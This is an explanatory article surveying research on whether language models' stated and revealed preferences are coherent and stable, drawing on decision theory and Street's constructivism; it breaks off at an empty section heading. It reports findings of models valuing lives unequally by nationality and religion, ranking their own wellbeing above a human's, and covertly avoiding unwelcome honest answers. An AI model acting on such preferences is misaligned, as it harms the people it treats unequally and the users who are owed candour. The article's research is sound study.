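# Empirical evidence on the coherence and stability of language model preferences

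## What it means for a model's preferences to be coherent and stable

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, will usually answer when asked which of two outcomes they prefer. Researchers have asked them thousands of such questions to see whether the answers form a pattern. In some studies the answers fit a single scale of value, and the fit is better in more capable models. In others the answers change with the wording, fail stricter tests, drift as a conversation grows longer, or have little to do with what the model does when carrying out a task. The disagreement matters for predicting how these systems will behave, and for constructivism, a family of views in moral philosophy on which a creature has reasons only if they follow from its own point of view.

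A model's preferences are coherent when its choices are consistent with one another under a single way of asking. They are stable when the model makes the same choices after a change in wording, context, role or time that gives it no new reason to choose differently.

### How a language model comes to give an answer

The core of a language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers. The network takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In the first stage of training, developers run an enormous body of writing through the network and repeatedly adjust the numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. A network that predicts well can continue a recipe, a court judgment or the speech of a villain in a novel. This stage doesn't select one speaker whose opinions the network should give.

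A second stage of training turns the network into an assistant. Developers train it on sample conversations between a user and an assistant, and then on people's judgements of its own answers. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to give higher scores to the kind they favour, and the assistant is trained further to produce answers that score highly. These scores are a scale of value of a sort, but they rank texts. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, warn against confusing the scores with any values the assistant itself has.

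The trained network outputs only a probability for each possible next token. To produce an answer, the program picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. If the network gives "A" a 70% probability and "B" 30%, and the question is asked in ten separate conversations, about seven of the answers will be A. An operator can turn the randomness off so that the program always picks the most probable token, but then a 51% preference looks the same as a 99% preference, which is a good reason to keep the randomness and count the answers. When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, its answers can also vary because one early token can change the rest of the reasoning.

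### Preferences, cycles and utility functions

In these tests, a preference is a disposition to choose one option over another, whatever does or does not go on inside the chooser. This definition requires less than the everyday sense of the word, since people usually think of a preference as something they feel. Paul Samuelson proposed a similar change in economics in 1938, defining preferences by choice alone and dropping all reference to mental states, but most of his colleagues did not follow him, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006). The definition is appealing for language models because researchers can count a model's choices without first settling whether it is conscious. The drawback is that a disposition to print the letter A may have little to do with valuing anything.

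Decision theorists require a set of preferences to be complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two options x and y, the chooser prefers x, prefers y, or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if a chooser who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z.

A model's preferences are intransitive if they form a cycle. For example, a model advising on how to spend a grant might choose mosquito nets over a library, the library over a park, and the park over the nets. Each choice would be unremarkable on its own, but together they leave no best option, so someone following the model's advice could not decide what to fund.

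The famous argument that cyclic preferences are a defect is the money pump, which Frank Ramsey came up with in the 1920s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and who will pay ten cents to exchange a stamp for one she prefers. Starting with A, she pays to swap it for C, then C for B, and then B for A. She now has her original stamp and thirty cents less, and she would make the same trades again. The argument assumes that she can trade stamps against money and that each swap remains worth some payment to her however much she has already spent.

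A careful chooser can still have cyclic preferences. In Schumm's 1987 example, a buyer compares three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. The buyer prefers the first box to the second for its red ball, the second to the third for its green ball, and the third to the first for its blue ball. In each pairing, the other two colours seem equally attractive. The third box's red ball, for instance, seems as attractive as each of the other two, although the buyer can tell those two apart. Differences too small to notice in one pairing can thus become noticeable in another, and a chooser that attends to whatever stands out in each pair can form a cycle without making a mistake in any single comparison.

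If preferences over a finite list of outcomes are complete and transitive, a utility function can represent them by assigning each outcome a number, so that the preferred outcome always has the higher number. If someone ranks the nets above the library and the library above the park, the numbers could be 3, 2 and 1. They could also be 900, 2 and −40, since only the order matters. No numbers can represent the cycle, because the number for the nets would have to be higher than itself. A utility function only summarises choices, so finding one that fits a model's answers does not by itself show that the network stores such numbers or uses them to decide.

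Researchers need choices among gambles to give meaning to the gaps between the numbers. Under the expected utility property, a gamble is worth the probability-weighted average of the values of its outcomes. A fair coin toss between outcomes worth 10 and 0 is then worth 5, so a chooser who is indifferent between the toss and a third outcome values that outcome halfway between the other two.

A person may be unable to say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda, and more thought may not help. Completeness is hard to check in a model because the usual method, a forced choice between two options, hides gaps of this kind. In the version that Mazeika and colleagues use, the prompt describes two states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and tells the model to reply with only "A"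 or "B", even if it has no view. Over many draws, both indifference and a true gap may come out near fifty-fifty, so a researcher cannot distinguish them from the letters alone.

### Choices with noise in them

Under the strict definitions, a single inconsistent answer can violate transitivity, and very few people would meet them. The standard solution is to use random utility models, which treat each choice as a comparison of underlying scores plus random noise.

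The idea comes from psychology. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Louis Thurstone wanted to measure qualities that have no physical measure, such as the excellence of handwriting. A judge who compares the same two specimens on different occasions will sometimes change the verdict. Thurstone supposed that each look at a specimen produces an impression somewhere on a scale, that the impressions of one specimen scatter around their most common value in a bell curve, and that the judge picks whichever specimen makes the higher impression at that moment. Verdicts therefore change often when two specimens are close on the scale and almost never when they are far apart. Thurstone acknowledged that the scale is an artificial construct, which he defined so that the scatter would form a bell curve.

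Mazeika and colleagues put outcomes in place of handwriting. Each outcome has a mean utility μ and a variance σ². To compare x with y, divide the gap between their means by the standard deviation of the combined noise:

$$d = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

The chance that the model chooses x over y, written P(x ≻ y), is then Φ(d), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a distance in standard deviations into a probability. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, d is 1 and the model should choose x about 84% of the time. If both variances are 2 instead, d is 0.5 and the figure falls to about 69%.

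The formula assumes that the noise on x and the noise on y are independent. Thurstone's full law also has a correlation term, because a judge in a generous mood may see more merit in both specimens. Thurstone was willing to set this term to zero for complicated objects such as handwriting, as a simplification.

The other common choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each option a single score s, with no variance of its own, and uses a logistic curve:

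$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_x-s_y)}}$$

A difference of 1 now gives 73%, rather than the 84% above, because the two models use different units. Developers commonly use this formula to train the scoring models in reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Either formula lets us test noisy choices for coherence. If x, y and z are one unit apart on Thurstone's scale, with x highest and a variance of 0.5 each, the formula predicts that a model will choose x over y 84% of the time, y over z 84% of the time, and x over z 98% of the time. If the first two rates held but the model chose x over z only 60% of the time, no positions on the scale would fit all three rates with equal variances, even though the majority choices would still rank the outcomes consistently.

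The same example shows why a count of cycles is hard to interpret on its own. With only one draw per pair, this perfectly ordered chooser would still produce a cycle about 4% of the time. A chooser that tossed a coin for every pair would produce one only 25% of the time, since just two of the eight possible sets of answers about three options are cycles. Repeating the questions helps because, in both models, the option with the higher mean or score wins more than half of the draws. Noise of this kind therefore cannot explain a cycle that persists in the majority choices however often the researcher repeats the questions.

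Letting the variances differ makes the test easier to pass. In Thurstone's count, n items give n(n−1)/2 observed proportions and 2n−2 unknown scale values and spreads. With four items there are six of each, so no proportions are left over to test the fit. With twenty there are 190 proportions and 38 unknowns, so a good fit is informative. In *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone called the unit of his law "frankly subjective" but noted that the law provides formal checks of internal consistency. Those checks depend on having more proportions than unknowns.

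### Coherence, stability and action

A model's preferences can be coherent or stable without being both. Suppose a model ranks the nets first, the library second and the park third when the options in each pair are labelled A and B, but reverses the ranking when they are labelled 1 and 2. A utility function fits either set of answers perfectly, so the preferences are coherent under each labelling, but they are badly unstable between the two. If a model instead preferred the nets to the library, the library to the park and the park to the nets in every wording, month after month, its preferences would be stable but incoherent.

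Some changes of answer are not faults. A model that switches from the park to the nets after learning of a malaria outbreak has a reason to switch, but a new label gives it no such reason. Researchers have to judge the cases in between, such as an instruction to play a character or fifty earlier turns of conversation, which might or might not bear on the choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some authors hold that people's overall preferences do not exist in advance and that people construct them when asked. If that were true of a language model, the wording would help produce the preference, and there might be no underlying ranking for better wording to uncover.

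Averaging a model's answers can make instability look like indifference. Models often show an order effect, a tendency to pick the option in a certain position or with a certain label regardless of its content. Mazeika and colleagues therefore ask each question in both orders and pool the answers. This is a sensible precaution, but a model that always answers A will choose x in one order and y in the other, and the pooled data will record it as indifferent between them.

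A second distinction is between stated and revealed preferences. A stated preference is what a model says it prefers when its answer has no consequences, as when it picks the library but nobody builds or cancels one. A revealed preference is what a model's choices show when it must act on them, as when it selects one of two tasks and then has to do that task. A model could rank hundreds of outcomes on a questionnaire without a single cycle and still act in ways that the ranking does not predict.

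### Street's evaluative standpoint

Coherence has a larger role in the philosopher Sharon Street's view, where it determines what reasons an agent has. In *Constructivism about Reasons* (2008), she argues that something is a reason for an agent because the judgment that it is one withstands scrutiny from the agent's other judgments about reasons (quoted in full in Guardo, *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*). Sankaran (2014), in *Two Essays on Constructivism*, emphasises that the standards are the agent's own and that every judgment can be tested against the rest. Street (2010), in *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?*, calls this the "practical standpoint characterization" of constructivism. An evaluative standpoint is the connected set of a valuer's judgments about what matters, from which the valuer's reasons follow. Street's example is Ann, who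 values counting blades of grass above all else and sees no reason to buy a calculator. Ann has a reason to buy one anyway, because it would serve what she values. Schwartz and Velasco (2018), in *Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism*, dispute the logic of this step, but on their account too, Ann's own commitments determine what she ought to do.

For Street, a person's judgments about reasons have to cohere, because no such judgment can exist in isolation. Someone who claims conclusive reason to get to Rome at once, and in full awareness denies any reason to take the plane that is the only way there, has not made a judgment about reasons at all. Many lesser conflicts can be resolved. The seminar handout *Applications in Metaethics* (2013) describes Beth, who judges that she has conclusive reason to eat a bowl of chili and conclusive reason to live a long, healthy life, unaware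 that the chili contains peanuts that would kill her. The deeper judgment prevails, meaning the one that she holds more strongly and that lies nearer the centre of her web of judgments. Some conflicts cannot be resolved this way because neither judgment is deeper. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* describes a diner who judges, without much conviction, both that she ought to choose the soup over the salad and that she ought to choose the salad over the soup. By Street's standards neither counts as a judgment, so the diner has no reason to order either. The paper presents this as an objection to constructivism, since surely there is something to be said for each dish. A constructivist who accepts the result holds that a valuer has no reasons on a matter when her judgments about it conflict directly and she has no deeper judgment to decide between them.

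The handout also objects to the appeal to depth, because ranking judgments by strength and centrality is itself a substantive claim about what people ought to do. Street answers that the question is about this agent's reasons, and that the agent is, in an important sense, to be identified with what she values most strongly and centrally. This answer assumes that the agent has such central values. A disposition to pick A over B is not yet a judgment about reasons, and it is a separate question whether measured coherence in a language model is evidence that the model has central values.

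## Surveys of forced choices: evidence that coherence rises with capability

The best-known evidence that language models have coherent preferences comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika and colleagues, February 2025). It gave 23 models forced choices among 500 outcomes and found that a utility function predicts the choices of more capable models better. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) reported a similar trend in 20 mostly newer models that had to do the tasks they chose. However, some of the trend may arise without any improvement in the underlying order of preferences. Weaker models often pick an option because of its position, which adds preference cycles, and stronger models give firmer answers, which removes them.

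### Five hundred outcomes

Some of the outcomes happen to the model, such as receiving a kayak or $500,000, or becoming a fry cook at McDonald's. Others are news events, such as a US government shutdown, a 10% fall in global poverty, or an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. Because these outcomes have so little in common, it is more surprising to find them on one scale than it would be for similar ones. But almost any chooser would take the kayak over the asteroid impact, and every easy pair like this makes the answers look more orderly.

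Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about in practice. Mazeika and colleagues begin with a random selection of pairs in which every outcome appears equally often, and fit Thurstone's model to the answers. They then ask about new pairs whose fitted means are close together and whose outcomes have appeared in few comparisons so far, refit the model, and repeat. This takes fewer questions because a choice between outcomes that are close together helps to locate both on the scale, while a choice between outcomes at opposite ends adds almost no information.

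Most of the experiments present every pair in both orders and sample ten responses to each prompt, with the ordinary amount of randomness. Suppose a model picks the carbon tax in nine of ten responses when it is option A and in seven of ten when it is option B. Pooling the two orders gives an 80% preference for the tax.

The fitted model has a mean and a variance for each outcome, a thousand numbers in all, so it could match many of the answers used to fit it even if those answers had little consistent order. The researchers therefore test it on pairs they held back, checking whether the outcome with the higher fitted mean is the one the language model chose more often. Guessing would score 50%. The score depends only on the direction of each preference, so a 51% majority counts as much as a 99% one.

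### What changes with capability

Mazeika and colleagues measure a model's capability by its score on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering school, university and professional subjects. Accuracy on the held-back pairs rises steadily with this score. More capable models are also more decisive (their pooled choices lie further from fifty-fifty) and produce fewer cycles. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples form a cycle, compared with the 25% that coin-flipping would give.

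The researchers also tested whether models value lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, at their expected utility. They fitted a utility to each lottery from the models' choices between lotteries and ordinary outcomes, then compared it with the probability-weighted average utility of the prizes. The average error shrinks as capability rises. A model might pass this test by doing arithmetic with the probabilities in the prompt, so the researchers added uncertain events with no stated probabilities. For example, the utility of "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" should equal the average utility of the possible Democratic winners, weighted by how likely the model considers each one. This error also falls with capability, with a correlation of about −0.68.

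A similar pattern appears with means and ends. Each of 20 small scenarios has two starting situations and two final ones, with a stated chance of moving from each start to each end. A model's choices are used to estimate the utility it assigns to each situation. If the model values the starting situations for what they lead to, their utilities should follow from those chances and the utilities of the final situations. The utilities of more capable models fit this prediction more closely. The fit became much worse when the researchers substituted unrealistic chances, so that working hard made a promotion less likely. The models may therefore have relied more on what usually leads to what than on the stated chances.

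In another test, models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum in Boston. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, did so 36.6% of the time. This is good evidence that the rankings are not just a product of the A-or-B format, since the questions did not limit models to two options. It is weaker evidence of how models would act, because the questions were hypothetical and even the best models often named something other than their top-ranked option.

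More capable models were not closer to textbook rationality on every measure. When offered $1,000 now or a different sum after a delay of one to 60 months, they discounted the future in a more hyperbolic way. The value they placed on money fell steeply over the first months of delay and more slowly after that, as it tends to for people. A hyperbolic discounter may prefer $1,100 in thirteen months to $1,000 in twelve, but a year later take the $1,000 at once rather than wait a month for the $1,100. Economists usually treat such a reversal as an inconsistency over time. Mazeika and colleagues instead emphasise that hyperbolic discounting gives considerable weight to the distant future.

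As models become more capable, their utilities also become more alike, including across companies. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this is because the models' training text overlaps. If they are right, the fitted utilities partly reflect an ordering that is common in human writing, which better predictors of text reproduce more faithfully. A constructivist could still count that ordering as the model's own, since people also get most of their values from others. But the convergence makes a good fit weaker evidence that each model has worked out a point of view for itself.

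All these trends are correlations across models that differ in many ways. The more capable models are usually larger and newer, and they have had more training as assistants. Comparing finished models cannot show which of these differences causes the trends.

### Exchange rates between lives

The result that attracted most attention concerns the value that models place on different people's lives. Mazeika and colleagues gave models choices between outcomes that each involve some number N of a good X, such as N lives saved in a given country, and fitted a curve to the resulting utilities:

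$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

An exchange rate is the number of units of one good that has the same fitted utility as one unit of another. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, one Japanese life had about the same utility as ten American lives, and one atheist life about the same as ten Christian lives. The model's own wellbeing also had a higher utility than that of a middle-class American. When asked directly, the same model may answer that it does not prefer one country's people to another's.

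The logarithm makes these exchange rates very sensitive to the slope. If two goods have the same slope a, the exchange rate between them is e raised to the power (difference in b)/a. With a difference in b of 1.15, the rate is about 3 to 1 at a slope of 1, 10 to 1 at 0.5, and 100 to 1 at 0.25. So when a model's choices depend little on how many people each option saves, even a modest leaning towards one nationality will produce an extreme exchange rate.

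The researcher Olli Järviniemi, commenting on the paper on the forum LessWrong, urged care in interpreting such figures. Someone who hears that GPT-4o would trade ten American lives for one Japanese life will probably assume that it would use that ratio when giving military advice or comparing charities. Researchers could test this by putting the model in such situations and varying the nationalities. The published rate comes from a curve fitted to choices between one-line descriptions, and the model may not apply the same rate elsewhere.

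### Models that do the tasks they choose

Wang and colleagues had models choose between tasks to perform instead of hypothetical outcomes. In each trial, a model sees two tasks, writes A or B on the first line, and then does the task it chose. They ran three such experiments on 20 models from ten developers, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. They regard the choices as revealed preferences, although the design doesn't establish that one task is more burdensome for a model than another.

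In one experiment, models chose between two versions of the same task, one with twice as many items as the other. Three kinds of task were tedious (converting temperatures, sorting words alphabetically and writing Roman numerals) and three were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms). Models might choose the shorter version just to write less, so the researchers compared tedious and creative tasks with the same length of output. Models picked the shorter version more often when the task was tedious. Among the nine models that always reason before answering, this gap widened with capability, with a correlation of 0.83. Among the nine that never do, the correlation was 0.58 and not statistically significant.

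A second experiment used 180 real questions from Quora, divided equally among nine types, and 20 artificial "leisure" questions. To make the leisure questions, the researchers let models write about anything they liked, then had another model invent questions that would have prompted the results. Nearly every model preferred the leisure questions, followed by requests to explain a concept or troubleshoot a problem. Requests for recommendations and for ethical judgments ranked near the bottom in all 20 models. Preferences were scored on the Elo scale used in chess, and the typical gap between the top and bottom types exceeded 600 points, which means a model would choose the top type over the bottom one about 97% of the time.

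Wang and colleagues then looked for features of questions that attract or repel models. They fitted an effect for each of 15 features while holding the others constant:

| Feature of the question | Effect in Elo points | Chance of being chosen over an otherwise similar question |
|---|---|---|
| A very helpful answer is possible | +204 | 76% |
| High risk that an answer does harm | −120 | 33% |
| An honest answer would be unwelcome | −310 | 14% |
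| Explicit obscenity | −463 | 7% |

They describe the aversion to unwelcome truths as covert sycophancy, in which a newer model picks a different question when an older one would have flattered the user. They infer this from the pattern, and acknowledge that a preference may depend on an unlabelled feature that tends to accompany the labelled one. The models also labelled the questions themselves, and agreed only moderately on which features each question had.

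The third experiment used GDPval, OpenAI's collection of realistic professional assignments. Models chose between assignments from nine sectors of the economy and began work, without being told that the researchers would cut them off after 300 tokens. Professional, scientific and technical services ranked highest and real estate lowest, with retail and finance also unpopular. Models agreed less about sectors than about types of question. The correlation between a typical pair's rankings was 0.53 for sectors and 0.79 for types of question.

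Developers would have no obvious reason to train most of these preferences into a product. Companies sell assistants partly to do tedious work. Wang and colleagues conclude that many of the preferences are emergent, meaning that training objectives do not easily explain them. They had no access to versions of the networks from before assistant training, so they could not check at what stage each preference appeared. The leisure result may also have a simple cause. The models' free writing was very uniform, with a labelling model describing 336 of 400 essays as "contemplative". If a network already gives such text a high probability, it may both produce it when writing freely and choose questions that call for it. That would still be a preference in the sense of a disposition to choose, but it might not involve any judgment that contemplation is worthwhile.

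### How order effects change the trend

Wang and colleagues found that more capable models produced fewer cycles. On the questions, the correlation between capability and the logarithm of the cycle rate was −0.67. With six other measures of capability, including a model's release date, the correlation ranged from −0.64 to −0.82. More capable models also had stronger preferences, measured as the average distance of the fitted choice probabilities from 50%. The correlation was 0.51 on the questions and 0.55 on the occupational tasks. Two research groups using different tasks and different measures of capability have now found that coherence rises with capability.

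Some models, however, chose largely by position. Llama 3.3 70B was the most extreme, with odds of about 257 to 1 of choosing the first option over an equally attractive second one on occupational tasks. The researchers showed the two options in random order and counted cycles directly from the answers, without correcting for position. A model that always takes the first option therefore chooses at random with respect to content, and about a quarter of its triples will be cycles.

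They then dropped every model whose bias gave one position at least a 76% chance of being chosen when the options were equally attractive. On the questions, this removed six models, and the correlation weakened only slightly, to −0.60, and remained statistically significant. The rank correlation fell to −0.43 and was no longer significant. On the occupational tasks, it removed seven models, and the correlation among the remaining 13 was just −0.25. The p-value was 0.42, meaning that a correlation at least this strong would occur by chance about two times in five if capability and cycles were unrelated.

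The occupational result does not rule out the trend. With 13 models, a correlation of −0.25 is compatible with true values from about −0.7 to 0.35. Five of the seven models removed were also among the eight least capable, so the comparison lost much of the low end of the capability range, where a trend would be easiest to see. Overall, the evidence for the trend is good on questions and poor on occupational work.

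Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered figures because they consider a cycle incoherent whether it comes from a position bias or from conflicting values. This is reasonable for predicting whether a model's choices can be exploited, as in a money pump. It is less helpful for learning what the model values, because a habit of answering A carries no information about the options. The two studies' cycle rates are not directly comparable, since Wang and colleagues count this habit as incoherence, while Mazeika and colleagues average their results so that it appears as indifference.

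The comparisons also cannot show whether a model ranks all 200 questions on a single scale. Models compared each question with only nine others, one from each of the other types, so the data fall into 20 separate groups of ten, with no comparisons between groups. The occupational tasks fall into 20 groups of nine. A low cycle rate therefore shows consistent ordering only within each group.

### Further replications on 2026 models

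In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the original procedure on seven recent models, including GPT-5.4 mini, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.6 Plus. They fitted a separate scale for each model in each of four domains: saving people of various religions, saving animals of various species, saving people from various countries, and US policy proposals. The 28 scales predicted between 88.9% and 100% of choices on held-out pairs, averaging 94.4%.

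Some of this success comes from easy numerical comparisons. In the religious domain, where accuracy averaged 98.6%, the three best outcomes for every model involved saving 1,000 people, and the three worst involved saving one. A model that simply preferred larger numbers would get most of those pairs right. Accuracy on policy proposals averaged 92.1%, the lowest of the four domains but still high, and this result is more impressive because the proposals have no such numbers to rank them by.

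The scaling trend has almost vanished in this set. Qwen3.5 9B, a small model by current standards, reached 93.6%, slightly above the much larger DeepSeek V3.2. Seven models are too few to establish a plateau, but small models now seem to do well enough on this test that it reveals little about differences among stronger ones.

Unequal exchange rates also seem to have persisted. In questions about saving people from terminal illness, the country outcomes that the seven models ranked highest mostly concerned people in Africa and in South and Southeast Asia, while Russia, Saudi Arabia and several rich European countries were at the bottom. A model could produce this ranking without valuing some nationalities' lives less than others, if it treated nationality as a clue to who is least likely to get medical help otherwise.

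The Center for AI Safety, the group behind the original study, found similar evidence in a follow-up, *AI Wellbeing* (2026). The study concerns what its researchers call functional wellbeing, the extent to which a model behaves as though some experiences were good for it and others bad. It covers 56 models, according to Gioino (2026) in *Fortune*. Its measures include utilities fitted to models' comparisons of past experiences, and the separate measures agree better in more capable models. Agreement is still loose, with an average correlation of 0.47 between models' self-reports and their comparisons across 42 models, according to the review *Do bots feel bad?* (2026). Either measure therefore accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in the other.

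### Decisiveness and near-indifference

Decisiveness is an uncertain guide to completeness. A complete ranking can include any number of ties, but it can't have gaps, where someone neither prefers one option nor is indifferent between them. Philosophers usually test for a gap by slightly improving one option. Someone who is indifferent between saving the pyramids and saving the giant panda should choose the pyramids if a small nearby tomb would be saved too, whereas someone with a gap will probably still have no preference. Averaging how firmly a model answers does not include this test. Mazeika and colleagues call decisiveness "one proxy" for completeness and note that firm answers could still form a random pattern.

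Decisiveness also affects the count of cycles. Take three options evenly spaced on Thurstone's scale, each with a variance of 0.5, and suppose that a model gives one answer per pair. The chance of a cycle depends on the size of the gaps:

| Gap between neighbouring options | How often the higher neighbour wins | Chance of a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 55% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 16% |
| 1 | 84% | 4% |
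| 1.5 | 93% | 0.6% |

The order of the options is the same in every row, so a series of models could go from nearly 25% cycles to fewer than 1% just by becoming less noisy about a shared ranking. Mazeika and colleagues calculate their cycle rates from preferences sampled in this way, so the fall in cycles and the rise in decisiveness that they report are partly the same finding.

The low cycle rate in the largest models is still informative. If a model gave firm answers that followed no order, a quarter of its triples would be cycles, so firm answers with fewer than 1% cycles require a good deal of order. But three outcomes picked at random from 500 will usually be far apart in the model's ranking, like the kayak, the carbon tax and the asteroid, so the rate is weak evidence that the model ranks similarly valued outcomes consistently. A high cycle rate in a weaker model is harder to interpret,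 because it could reflect either conflicting preferences or a single ordering with small gaps and a lot of noise.

Asking the same question many times can help separate these possibilities. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) repeatedly asked seven small and medium-sized open models to choose between every pair of items in several sets of 50. They estimated how much inconsistency a single ordering would produce if the same kind of random noise affected every option. The actual choices were more inconsistent than that in nearly every combination of model and task, so near-indifference alone cannot explain the cycles in these models.

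## Stricter tests of whether one ordering lies behind the choices

The surveys fit a scale of value to choices among a fixed list of outcomes, which is easier than it sounds. Three research groups have tried stricter tests. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) improves an option in small steps and checks that models choose it more often. Chawla and colleagues work out whether any single ordering could have produced a model's answers, and fit a mixture of several orderings to them. *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) offers models points in a game in exchange for accepting penalties such as being shut down. Models look less orderly in these tests than in the surveys, but part of the difference comes from how the researchers score the answers.

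### Improving an option step by step

If a model prefers a new library to a new park, it should also prefer a better library to the same park. Otherwise its preferences form a cycle, since it presumably prefers the better library to the original one. Ajayi and colleagues base their test on this idea, which they take from the philosopher Caspar Hare.

They began with the outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues used and kept those with a feature that can vary by degree. This excluded outcomes such as abolishing the US Electoral College, which either happens or doesn't. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then wrote three worse and three better versions of each remaining outcome, making a seven-tier ladder with the original in the middle. A ladder about a recession might run from a long depression to a brief slowdown.

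The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to check 146 ladders and kept the 100 that met three conditions. GPT-5.5 had to rank a ladder's seven tiers in exactly the intended order, agree with that order in at least 95% of head-to-head comparisons, and find no strong evidence that some other feature was also changing. The last condition was lenient because inconclusive results counted as passing. Only nine of the 146 ladders clearly passed it, and another 115 were inconclusive.

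Each tier then competes against the same 30 comparison statements. The model answers every question 20 times, ten in each order, and the tier's win rate is the share of answers that favour it. One ladder and one comparison statement give a curve of seven win rates, such as this one:

10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75%, 90%

The curve passes because it never falls. Level stretches are allowed. If the fifth figure were 45% instead of 65%, the model would be choosing the fifth tier less often than the fourth, and the whole curve would fail even though it rises overall. A hundred ladders and 30 statements give 3,000 curves per model, and the model's score is the percentage of curves that never fall.

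When models compared two tiers of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average. But only 59.5% of their curves never fell, and that share ranged from 10.1% to 80.1% across 16 combinations of model and settings. Ajayi and colleagues argue that this gap is a failure of internal coherence, because the models' reversals against outside statements conflict with their own direct choices.

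The gap is real but smaller than the two percentages make it look. Each curve has six steps, and a fall at any one of them is enough for the whole curve to fail. If falls occurred independently, a model could score 59.5% with about 92% of its steps going the right way.

### Flat curves and small reversals

A model can also do well on this measure by ignoring the tiers. If it always answered A, every tier would win 10 times out of 20, and all 3,000 curves would pass because they would be flat at 50%. The models in the study do far too well on direct comparisons to be choosing by position alone, but a model may respond very little to the tier when the other option is quite different.

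Some flat curves are consistent with coherent preferences. If the comparison statement describes a catastrophe, for example, a sensible chooser will avoid it whichever tier is offered instead. But such a curve provides no evidence that the model weighs the feature that the ladder varies.

Ajayi and colleagues therefore also test each curve for a statistically significant upward trend. The table gives the results for the six models they tested with reasoning both off and on.

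| Model | Better tier chosen directly (off → on) | Curves that never fall (off → on) | Curves with a significant upward trend (off → on) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 95.8% → 98.5% | 25.3% → 58.2% | 86.1% → 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 98.4% → 99.2% | 54.1% → 74.3% | 82.3% → 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.0% → 99.4% | 41.3% → 58.6% | 77.2% → 66.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 97.7% → 94.2% | 71.9% → 74.0% | 89.6% → 74.3% |
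| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% → 98.2% | 76.0% → 80.1% | 63.5% → 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 98.6% → 97.5% | 79.5% → 70.7% | 79.1% → 75.8% |

Opus 4.6 looks the most coherent on the main measure, with a score of 80.1%, but its choices depend less on the tiers than any other model's. Only 58.0% of its curves show an upward trend, so at least 22% must pass without one. Its average win rate is also notably flat from the first tier to the seventh.

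Random variation can also make a curve fail when it should pass. If a model's true win rates were those in the example above, and it gave 20 independent answers per tier, its measured win rate would fall somewhere more than half the time. Ajayi and colleagues avoid most of this problem by turning off the randomness, so repeated answers to one prompt should rarely differ.

This also means that a trivial change in wording can lower the win rate by 50 points. If the network gives the tier a 51% probability, all ten answers in that order favour it, but if the wording of the next tier lowers this to 49%, all ten switch. The researchers describe a resampling check for reversals that chance could explain, but their main scores don't use it. They report that the best-fitting curve that only rises or only falls explains about 93% of the variation in win rates, so most of the failures are probably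 local dips in a clear trend.

The lowest score, 10.1%, should be set aside. It belongs to GLM-4.5 Base, a model without assistant training, which the researchers scored from the probabilities it gave to the letters. Exact probabilities almost never tie, so even a nearly level curve can fail. The researchers attribute the low score to strong trends in the wrong direction, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that 87.4% of the model's curves rise significantly. Without this model, the average is 62.8% and the lowest score is 25.3%.

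### Does reasoning make models more coherent?

Turning reasoning on raised the scores of the three GPT-5.4 models by 17 to 33 points, with the largest gain in the smallest model. GPT-5.4 Nano with reasoning scored higher than the full-size GPT-5.4 without it. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning matters more than size, and suggest that reasoning helps a model apply an ordering it already has.

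The effect is much less general than the results for those three models suggest. Opus 4.6 gained four points and Nemotron two, while GLM-4.5 Hybrid lost nine. The two groups also had different token limits when reasoning, 150 to 200 for the GPT-5.4 models and 3,000 for the other three.

In all six models, reasoning also reduced the share of curves with an upward trend. A model that thinks before answering may settle on one option and keep choosing it whichever tier is offered. Some of the improvement could therefore come from curves that became flat, rather than from curves that stopped falling but still responded to the tiers. Both probably happened, since GPT-5.4 Nano's gain is much larger than its loss of trends, and its held-out choices also became easier to predict from the tiers and comparison statements.

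Scores also vary by subject. With reasoning on, models averaged 89% on ladders about life and species but 39% on those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training text, which would make contested subjects harder. This is plausible, but there are only four ladders about life and species, three about personal freedom, and one about religion, where scores were also low.

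### How far the ladders conflict with the trend in capability

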